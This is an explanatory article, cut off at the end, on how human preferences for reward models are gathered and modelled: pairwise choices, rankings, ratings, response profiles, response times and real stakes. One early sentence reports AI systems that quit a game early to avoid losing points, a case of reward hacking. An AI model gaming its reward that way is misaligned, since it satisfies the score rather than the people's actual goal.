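# Collecting human preference data for reward models: single choices, rankings, full response profiles and the effect of real stakes

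## What does a reward model learn from, and in what forms can people be asked?

A reward model gives a numerical score to what an AI system writes or does. Developers train it on human feedback. People indicate which of the system's outputs they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict these preferences for outputs nobody has judged. The developers then train the AI system to score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known with ChatGPT, and researchers have also used it for robots, games and image generators.

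What a reward model learns depends on how people are asked for their preferences. They can pick one of two options, rank several, or say in advance what they would choose in every situation that might arise, and their answers may or may not have real consequences for them. Experimental economists have compared these methods for decades, while machine learning researchers have largely settled on choices between two options.

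Developers ask people to judge outputs because they can rarely write the goal down, and judging is easier. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what a suitable reward function for a household robot would look like. They also collect cases in which a plausible reward function went wrong, such as systems that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert attributes part of the method's success to people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

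For a chatbot, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The developer takes a language model that can already follow instructions, gives it a prompt and samples two or more replies.
2. An annotator, the person who supplies the judgements, reads the replies and most often just picks the better of two.
3. The developer fits the reward model to a large number of these judgements, so that the replies people picked tend to score above the ones they passed over.
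4. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Developers often repeat this loop several times, because judgements about an older model's replies are less useful for training its successor. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's language model Llama 2. He also points out that the annotator's choice is only relative, so the chosen reply may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

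### What place human judgements still have

Language models now do much of the judging. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert describes AI feedback as the default, after some early doubts about whether it worked. Cost explains much of this. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs 1 to 10 dollars or more, while a label from a model costs less than one cent.

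Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, spent equal sums on human-labelled and AI-labelled preference data and trained three open models on each. They used direct preference optimisation, which fits the AI system to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. At every matched budget up to 1,000 dollars, the AI-labelled data did at least as well as the human data. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at 13,000 dollars, and for only two of the three models. It never did so on summarisation. However, the price of the human data is an estimate, and a language model decided which replies won, which may favour the AI-labelled data.

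Some developers collect no new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses a ready-made reward model and trains on the prompts from a well-known human preference dataset, but not on its human labels.

People still provide preference data, however. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" first among the tasks that crowd workers do to improve its models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model mentions preference data, synthetic data and chats that users rated with a thumbs button. Lambert says that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

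Human judgement is also still the standard for assessing AI judgement. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in an AI judge as any difference between its probability of preferring one reply to another and a person's, so measuring that bias requires asking people.

### Every answer as a noisy choice

To learn from an answer, a developer needs some assumption about how answers arise from preferences. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one that covers many ways of asking. A person faces a set of options C, each option c has a reward r(c) for that person, and the person picks c with probability

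$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The probability of an option is proportional to exp(β r(c)), and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. β is the noise parameter. When β is zero, all options are equally likely and the answer carries no information about the rewards. As β grows, the person picks the best option almost every time. For example, if three replies have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the person picks the best reply 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. With β = 3, they pick the best reply 95% of the time.

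The exponential form has a long history in psychology and economics, and Jeon and colleagues add a justification. If a researcher knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the exponential form is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least beyond that fact. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

Jeon and colleagues link each option to the AI behaviour it stands for, and r(c) is the reward of that behaviour. The option itself can be something else, such as a human action. For instance, someone who switches off a moving robot could either press the button or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing stands for the path the robot was about to take. The press therefore counts as a comparison of two paths, even though nobody asked a question. The researcher has to guess which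 options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong estimate of the reward. When an annotator compares two replies, both options are on the screen, so the researcher doesn't have to guess them.

With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(A))}{\exp(\beta\, r(A)) + \exp(\beta\, r(B))} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

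Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. A gap of one unit gives A a 73% chance of being chosen with β = 1 and a 95% chance with β = 3. The version commonly used for reward models, set out in Lambert's *Lecture 8*, omits β, which is the same as setting it to 1. The developer then looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

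### How much is asked, and what rests on the answer

Some questions collect more information from people than others. An annotator who picks one of two replies has two possible answers, while one who ranks four replies from best to worst has 24.

A response profile requires still more from participants, as the ultimatum game from economics shows. In this game, one participant offers another, the responder, a share of 10 dollars. The responder can accept or refuse, and if they refuse, both get nothing. Suppose offers are in whole dollars, so there are 11 possible offers, from 0 to 10. A responder who sees an offer of 3 dollars and accepts or refuses it makes a single choice. A responder who states which of the 11 offers they would accept, before seeing the real one, gives one of 2,048 possible response profiles.

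*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, classes pairwise picks and rankings as ordinal feedback because both order replies without showing how far apart they are. Ratings, such as a grade from 1 to 5 for one reply, count as cardinal. The distinction is not sharp in practice. Annotators for early versions of Claude marked their preference between two replies on an eight-point scale, and the developers, as Lambert notes, reduced the marks to a winner and a loser before training. Response profiles appear neither in that survey's taxonomy nor among the ten types of feedback that Kaufmann and colleagues tabulate.

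Each form of question can be asked with or without real stakes. A hypothetical answer has no material consequence for the person who gives it, whereas a person who makes an incentivised choice receives, or may receive, its outcome.

| Form | Nothing rests on the answer | The person may have to live with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | An annotator picks the better of two chatbot replies | A responder accepts or refuses an actual offer of 3 dollars |
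| Ranking or rating | An annotator orders four replies, or grades one from 1 to 5 | A participant ranks five snacks; the experimenter draws two at random and hands over the higher-ranked one |
| Response profile | A survey asks which of 11 offers a person would accept, and no money changes hands | Strategy method: a responder answers for all 11 offers, and the experimenter carries out the answer to the offer that arrives |

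Most of the human judgements behind reward models are hypothetical in the economists' sense, meaning that the person who picks a reply does not have to use it. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, an article about people in Europe who work for the annotation platform Outlier, quotes the platform's general instructions, which are to read the conversation so far, assess the replies of two models, decide which is better and justify the decision. These annotators earn 1,214 euros a month on average, according to research the newspaper describes, but their choices are still hypothetical because they are paid for the work and do not have to use the reply they pick.

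Some cases fall in between. When someone using a chatbot for their own purposes sees two replies side by side, they usually continue the conversation from the one they choose, so a careless choice has a small consequence for them.

The table's bottom row is distinct from its left-hand column because an answer can be contingent without being hypothetical. In a survey, "What would you do if the offer were 3 dollars?" is a hypothetical question. In the strategy method, the procedure economists use to collect response profiles, the experimenter looks up the responder's answer to the offer actually made and normally pays both participants accordingly. Only one of the 11 answers is used, but the responder doesn't know which one when giving them, so any of them could cost real money. An annotator, by contrast, compares replies that actually exist but faces no consequences for choosing badly.

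This confusion makes the experiments easy to misread. Suppose people refuse low offers more often in an unpaid questionnaire about all 11 offers than in a paid game with one offer. The difference could come from the lack of payment or from having to consider every offer at once, and a study that changes both cannot separate the two effects.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether the same question gets the same answer when asked again. Researchers call this test–retest reliability when the same person is asked twice. Validity is whether the answer matches what the person would actually do, or would endorse on reflection.

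An annotator who always picks the longer reply, without noticing it, will give almost the same answers on a retest. In the choice formula, this person has a large β and the wrong reward. The noise parameter accounts for random slips, which largely cancel out over many answers, but the formula has no term for a consistent error. The reward model therefore learns the error as a preference, and collecting more answers from the same annotator only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Lambert lists a preference for length among the biases that pass from the data to the finished model. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates about AI feedback, that human data has much noise and little bias while AI-labelled data has little noise and much bias.

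Banerjee and colleagues had a language model judge every pair of replies 32 times, in shuffled order. On helpfulness, an average of 92% of the votes agreed with the majority for that pair, which is a measure of reliability. To see whether an AI judge agrees with people, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task themselves. A different judge model, which scored the trained systems, agreed with them on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness comparisons. The gap between 92% and these figures does not measure either judge's bias, because the judges are different models. With 50 comparisons, the 72% and 76% figures could also each be off by about 12 points either way.

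The two researchers agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of those about summaries. Inter-annotator agreement is harder to interpret than a retest, because two people can each be consistent and still want different things. According to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most method sections in the major RLHF papers had no agreement statistics.

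Validity is harder to establish, partly because what people do can differ from what they endorse. Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, may buy cigarettes but wish not to want them. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference, and that researchers should therefore check what the answers measure before, or at least while, they refine ways of combining them. Repeating a question would catch only some of these cases, since a person can make up the same answer twice.

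## How much does one choice between two options reveal?

A choice between two replies shows which one the annotator preferred, but almost nothing about how strongly. A developer has to combine many choices to estimate the strength of a preference, and can do so with the Bradley–Terry model.

### From choices to rewards

With β set to 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the choice of reply A over reply B the probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). If the choices are independent, the probability of a whole dataset is the product of many such terms, which the developer wants to make as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign means that smaller is better. The result is the logistic loss. For n comparisons, in which reply w_i won and reply l_i lost, it is

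$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(w_i) - r(l_i)\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-[r(w_i) - r(l_i)]}\big)$$

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the reward model scores the two replies equally, 0.31 if it scores the chosen reply one unit higher, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen reply one unit lower. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss, and the largest adjustments come from choices that the current scores make unlikely.

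The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves it unchanged, and no amount of choice data can show whether a reply is worth 7 or 17. Choices also cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the noise parameter β, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities. Neither limit matters much for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because the same reply has the highest reward either way.

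Now suppose that the true reward gap between A and B is 1, so people pick A 73% of the time. A developer collects 100 independent choices, and 73 of them favour A. The estimated gap and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{73}{27} \approx 0.99, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{100 \times 0.73 \times 0.27}} \approx 0.23$$

A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. A hundred choices are enough to establish that A is better, but the gap could still be half or one and a half times the estimate. Halving the standard error would take 400 choices. A single choice gives no usable estimate, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and the best-fitting gap is infinite. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if all the choices come from the same rewards, and real annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves.

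### Close comparisons, and pairs that people judge only once

The standard error depends on p(1−p), where p is the probability that people pick the better option. This quantity is the Fisher information of one choice about the gap. It is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 when 90% of people pick the same option and 0.01 when 99% do. Matching the standard error of 0.23 in the example would take about 79 choices at even odds, but 219 when 90% of people agree.

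This is because people almost always pick the better reply when the gap is large, whatever its exact size. They pick it 98.2% of the time with a gap of 4 and 99.8% with a gap of 6, so a hundred choices would barely distinguish the two. Gaps of 0 and 2 are much easier to tell apart because the rates are 50% and 88%.

In practice, developers rarely have a hundred choices for one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the replies of competing chatbots. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each reply appears in one comparison, so N replies have only N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of N competitors from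 random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For example, if the only results are that A beat B once and C beat D once, the data give no basis for comparing A with C.

A reward model avoids this problem by using one function to score all replies instead of estimating each reply's score separately. A language model turns the prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the function computes the reward from that embedding. Each comparison adjusts the function, which also changes the scores of similar replies, including ones nobody has judged. Similarly, sports analysts use a new team's players and budget to predict how it will perform.

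Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can, in principle, learn from single choices between two options. If the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding, the network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. However, the guaranteed rate of convergence slows as the embedding gets longer, and language models use embeddings with thousands of numbers, so the theorem is little help in deciding how many comparisons to collect.

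Their bound on the error in a reward gap also has p(1−p) in the denominator, so they conclude that developers should compare replies close in reward. In their experiments, a language model wrote 10 replies to each prompt, and an existing reward model stood in for the annotator. But reward models trained on the two middle-ranked replies often failed to pick out better replies. Pairing the best reply with the worst worked much better.

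A simple case shows how both results can hold. Suppose the reward of a reply is a weight w times the number of correct facts in it, and the true weight is 1. The developer wants to learn w, because it determines the reward of every reply. If two replies differ by d facts, one choice between them carries information d²p(1−p) about w:

| Difference in correct facts | Share picking the better reply | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
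|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

A choice between two equally good replies is best for measuring the gap between them, but useless for learning what makes a reply good. The most useful pairs for learning that are ones where roughly nine in ten people would choose the same reply. Real embeddings have many dimensions, so the best spacing between replies will differ, but the two aims still require different pairs.

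Randomly drawn pairs may often be too close in reward. In the experiments, their average reward gap was similar to that of the middle-ranked pairs, and comparing replies to different prompts gave better reward models. But the simulated annotator scored everything on a single scale, and the experiments did not test whether people can sensibly compare a good poem with a good answer about tax.

### Direction without strength

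To pick the best of several replies, a reward model only has to put them in the right order, so Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model is optional. They trained classifiers to predict, from a reply alone, whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifier's score as the reward. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

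Knowing the order in which someone ranks outcomes is not enough to choose between actions when their outcomes are uncertain. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time. The gamble is worth taking if it wins 11 the other half of the time, but not if it wins 9. In both cases, someone who always picks the better outcome will choose winning over safety and safety over losing, so their choices between outcomes cannot show which action is right.

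Noise in people's choices helps to estimate how strongly they prefer an option. If people pick one option over its alternative 95% of the time and another over its alternative 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the first a larger advantage. But this requires repeated choices or very good generalisation from similar pairs, and it treats consistent preferences as strong ones. Nearly everyone would pick a reply without a typing error over an otherwise identical reply with one, so the estimated gap would be large even though few people would care much about the error.

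Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to recover strength from other information about the choice, such as how long it took. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Some people are also just faster than others, so the method compares response times only within groups where they mean roughly the same thing:

1. It sorts the comparisons into groups, for instance one per annotator.
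2. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. It adds an artificial item with a reward gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. It trains the reward model so that the predicted gaps between winners and losers reproduce the ranking.

If the predicted gaps in a group are s₁ to s_k, starting with the fastest choice, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{m=j}^{k} e^{s_m}}$$

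This is the earlier choice formula applied repeatedly, first to choose the comparison with the strongest preference, then the strongest of those left, and so on. The 1 in the denominator is the artificial item, since e⁰ = 1, and it keeps the winners' scores above the losers'. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes σ(s₁), the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

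With simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. Response time performed poorly on real judgements of text from the MultiPref dataset. The 227 crowd workers who made these judgements also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the link between speed and strength. Using the workers' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

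Agreement between annotators worked better. Four people had judged each MultiPref pair, and ranking pairs by how much the annotators agreed raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3 points. It also matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires paying several people to judge the same pair, and most pairs get only one judgement. The signal that costs nothing extra has so far worked only in simulation.

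Single choices also cover only situations that actually arise, and measuring the strength of each preference doesn't fix this. If 2% of the offers in an ultimatum game are for 1 dollar and 100 responders each see one offer, about two will face that offer, and there is a 13% chance that nobody will. A reward model has to predict responses to the missing situations from similar ones, whereas researchers who collect response profiles ask people about the missing situations directly.

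### What people compare in two stretches of behaviour

Reward models also learn from people who watch two short clips of a robot or a game character and pick the better one. The developer has to assume what people compare when they choose, and usually assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip.

Knox and colleagues think this is wrong, and give the example of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape lowers the reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

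They propose that people judge regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where V* is the most reward anyone could still collect from that point. For example, suppose each step costs 1 and the goal is five steps away, so V*(start) is −5. A clip with two steps towards the goal costs 2 and leaves three to go, which gives a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction also cost 2, but leave seven to go, for a regret of 4. The partial returns are equal, so the usual model predicts a coin toss. The regret model replaces the reward difference in the logistic function with the difference in regret, and predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

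To test the two assumptions, the researchers taught people a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Each move costs money, reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep loses 50. Because the researchers set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. They collected 1,812 choices from 50 people.

The average loss per choice was 0.69 for coin tossing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Regret fits modestly better than partial return, giving the choices people made a probability of about 57% (geometric mean) compared with 54%. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best possible behaviour, but the researchers designed the game to make that difficult.

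The wrong assumption can matter more than these figures suggest, because of the constant that choices cannot reveal. If both clips have three steps, adding 2 to each step's reward adds 6 to both partial returns, and the predicted choices stay the same. But a penalty of 1 per step becomes a reward of 1, so the van gets the most reward by never arriving. Knox and colleagues had to collect extra pairs in which one clip ended early, so that the constant no longer cancelled out. Without these pairs, the partial return model learned rewards that led to worse driving than random moves.

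Both models led to near-optimal driving with all the data, but the regret model did so more often when data were scarce. The distinction has mattered little for chatbots so far, because developers usually treat a whole reply as a single step. It will matter more if annotators judge parts of long tasks, where a good intermediate position can be worth more than what has been achieved so far.

### Changing how people answer

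A developer can try to get people to choose in the way a model assumes, instead of finding a model that fits their choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game.

In one experiment, the screen showed people each clip's partial return or regret but didn't tell them to use it. In another, the researchers taught people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, with feedback on practice pairs. They repeated this with a second game, set in space, to see whether the training carried over. The last experiment changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret.

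The table shows how often people chose the clip that the assumed rule favours.

| What the researchers changed | Assumed rule | People (changed / control) | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
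| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

It was easier to get people to choose by partial return than by regret, partly because their choices had fitted partial return badly to begin with. Training in regret did not carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to tiredness, and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return. Changing the question took almost no extra work, but it had a clear effect only for partial return.

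Most of these groups are very small. Each person judged about 50 pairs, and the significance tests treat the choices as independent observations, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also excluded many people for inattention or for misunderstanding the game, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so some of the difference between the groups may come from who was left.

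Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how people turn their rewards into choices, not the rewards themselves. On this view, the methods improve measurement, much as a clearer survey question does. The game provides some support because its own scoring gives a correct answer to compare with. Rewards learned from the choices of groups given these methods usually led to better driving by that scoring.

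A better fit to the assumed model does not guarantee a better reward model, as one exception showed. Training people in partial return in the original game raised the fit from 54% to 76%, but the learned rewards led to comparatively poor driving, which the researchers attribute to the unidentified constant.

The trained groups were also no longer answering a question about preference. People trained in partial return had to say which path had the highest "score so far". When asked how often they agreed that this path was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), while those trained in regret averaged 6.3. The partial-return group was applying a rule it only half accepted, which looks more like shaping people's answers than measuring their preferences.

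The problem is harder with a chatbot because there is no official score to check the learned reward against. If a developer told annotators always to pick the longer reply, the reward model would fit their choices very well but learn the wrong reward. An annotator's own bias towards length would also distort the reward. To show that a rule improves measurement, the developer would need evidence from outside the training data, such as whether people who never learned the rule prefer the resulting system.

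Sometimes, though, both questions are valid. Winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing, even if buying the ticket was a bad decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of choices about outcomes and about decisions, and fitting each set with the model that matches the question asked.

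## What do rankings and ratings add, and do they agree with choices?

Developers can ask annotators to rank several replies or rate each one, instead of asking for single choices. A ranking contains many comparisons, and a rating can show whether a reply is good, which no comparison can. But people who rate two replies often favour a different one from people who choose between them, so the form of the question affects what a reward model learns.

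### How much a ranking contains

Ranking four replies produces 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. These comparisons are not independent. If an annotator places A above B and B above C, the ranking already places A above C, so the third comparison adds no information.

A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information. Four replies have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, compared with 6 bits for independent choices on all six pairs. Nine replies have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most 18.5 bits, compared with 36 bits for independent choices on all 36 pairs.

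Rankings still save reading. An annotator would need at least 19 single choices to match the 18.5 bits in a ranking of nine replies, which means reading 38 replies if every pair is new. But nine replies are hard to keep in mind at once, and they all answer the same prompt.

OpenAI used rankings for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs and applied the logistic loss. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, which means that it learned the training examples too closely to generalise well. A reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model kept meeting the same text. The developers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. For a ranking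 of K replies, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where the sum covers every pair in which the annotator ranked i above j. Without the fraction in front, a ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four. The arrangement also saved computation, because the model had to score each reply only once.

### A ranking as a series of choices

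The Plackett–Luce model assigns a probability to the whole ranking instead of to its pairs. Like ResponseRank, it applies the choice formula repeatedly, but to replies: the annotator picks the best one, then the best of the rest, and so on. If r₁ is the reward of the reply in first place and rₙ that of the reply in last place, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{m=j}^{n} e^{r_m}}$$

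Suppose that A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A comes first with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1.65 + 1) = 0.51, and B then comes second with probability 1.65/(1.65 + 1) = 0.62. The correct order therefore has a probability of 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.32, about twice the 1/6 chance of guessing it at random. The reverse order has a probability of 0.07.

Multiplying the probabilities of the three pairs would give 0.28 instead. The figures differ because three independent choices can form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and with these rewards they would do so 21% of the time. A ranking cannot be circular, which removes some noise but would also hide a circular preference if someone had one.

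### Near-duplicate replies

The choice formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B does not depend on the other options available. With β set to 1, this ratio is exp(r(A) − r(B)), which contains no term for a third option.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system guesses someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding "feline" with the same reward gives each of the three a 33% chance. But adding a synonym for "cat" shouldn't make people less likely to prefer dogs, so a sensible prediction would be 50% for "dog" and 25% for each of the others. This matters for reward models because language models often write several replies that say nearly the same thing.

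Asking annotators only for the best reply can reverse what a reward model learns. Suppose that 60% of people prefer short replies and 40% prefer detailed ones, and that annotators pick the best of two short replies and one detailed reply. Those who prefer short replies split evenly between the two, so each short reply gets 30% of the picks, while the detailed reply gets 40%. A reward model fitted to these picks scores the detailed reply higher by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, so a system trained on it learns to write replies that most people like less. If the annotators had compared one short reply with one detailed reply, the short one would have scored higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

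Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for two styles of reply, assuming that people care only about style. If, in sets containing both styles, the majority's favourite makes up a larger share of the replies than its share of supporters, training on enough picks leads the system to the minority's style. In their simulations, 60% of people prefer one style, and the language model writes in it 80% of the time. In mixed sets of four, about 66% of the replies have the favoured style, which is more than 60%, so the system learns the minority's style. In mixed pairs, the share is always 50%, so the system learns the majority's style. The problem is more likely when the language model already writes mostly in the style people prefer. Direct preference optimisation fails in the same way.

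To test this on real text, the researchers took shorter replies from GPT-3.5 and longer ones from GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. A reward model trained on pairs predicted the choice correctly in about 70% of new pairs, which is roughly the most a 70:30 split allows. A reward model trained on sets with one GPT-3.5 reply and three GPT-4 replies did worse than guessing. The simulated annotators still picked a GPT-4 reply about 70% of the time, but those picks were split among three replies, so each got 23% while the lone GPT-3.5 reply got 30%. The test shows that this failure is possible, but it used a single prompt and deliberately lopsided sets, so it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs.

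Xu and colleagues mention, with some caution, the possible remedy of turning a pick from a larger set into several pairs, with the picked reply as the winner of each. This would not help in the example with three replies. Each person who picks the detailed reply adds two wins over short replies, while each person who picks a short reply adds only one win over the detailed one, so the detailed reply wins 57% of its comparisons with short replies.

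A full ranking helps because people who like short replies rank both of them above the detailed one. Splitting the rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did, then gives the same gap of 0.41 as asking about pairs directly. The Plackett–Luce model gives a gap of 0.69, which has the right sign but is too large. This calculation assumes that annotators make no mistakes, and real rankings would be noisier.

### Building a ranking from selected pairs

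Developers can also build a ranking from single choices, using earlier answers to choose the next pair. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, but an annotator who made no mistakes could in principle sort them with little more than 525 choices, since log₂(100!) ≈ 525.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, choose which items to compare by adapting the Swiss tournament used in chess, where each player meets an opponent with a similar score in every round. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, selects pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, meaning those with a high p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability that one item beats the other. In simulations with 100 items and around 550 comparisons, the Swiss methods recovered the items' true scores better than a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs. With larger budgets, the model fitted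 to random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain, which used fewer than 2,500.

The drawback is that annotators have to work in rounds, since the next pairs depend on the previous answers. The simulated annotators also judged every item by a single true score and erred more often when two scores were close. The scoring methods assume much the same thing, but real annotators may not judge this way.

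An accurate ranking of 100 replies also does not guarantee a good reward model. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos propose their method for collecting training data, but they measured only how closely the estimated scores of the 100 items matched the true ones. Pairs of items with close scores are useful for estimating those scores, but Sun and colleagues found that they are not well suited to training a reward model.

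### What a rating adds

A rating can show how good a reply is because points on the scale have fixed meanings, such as 1 for useless and 7 for perfect. Even a full ranking gives only the order of the replies, so the top one could be excellent or merely the best of a poor set.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, train a reward model on ratings by rescaling each one to a number a between 0 and 1 and minimising the squared error:

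$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\sigma(r(y_i)) - a_i\big)^2$$

For example, if a rating of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 is rescaled to 5/6, the best-fitting reward is ln 5 ≈ 1.6. Adding 10 to every reward would increase the loss, so ratings determine the additive constant, which choices leave undetermined.

Ratings also need fewer questions than pairwise choices, since five replies take five ratings but form ten pairs. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for its choices on 46,500 pairs. The choices cost more partly because they asked GPT-3.5 about each pair in both orders.

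Ratings are hard to compare because annotators use scales differently. The human annotators in the same study gave many replies a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time. If a lenient annotator and a strict one rate different replies, a reward model trained on their scores cannot separate strict scoring from worse replies. How each annotator orders the replies may still be informative.

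*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only this order. Its method, R4, learns from rated clips of simulated robots. Each training step works as follows.

1. It draws one clip from each rating class, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good".
2. The reward model predicts the total reward of each clip.
3. The method ranks the clips by predicted reward, using a smoothed form of ranking that training can adjust gradually.
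4. It changes the reward model to reduce the squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

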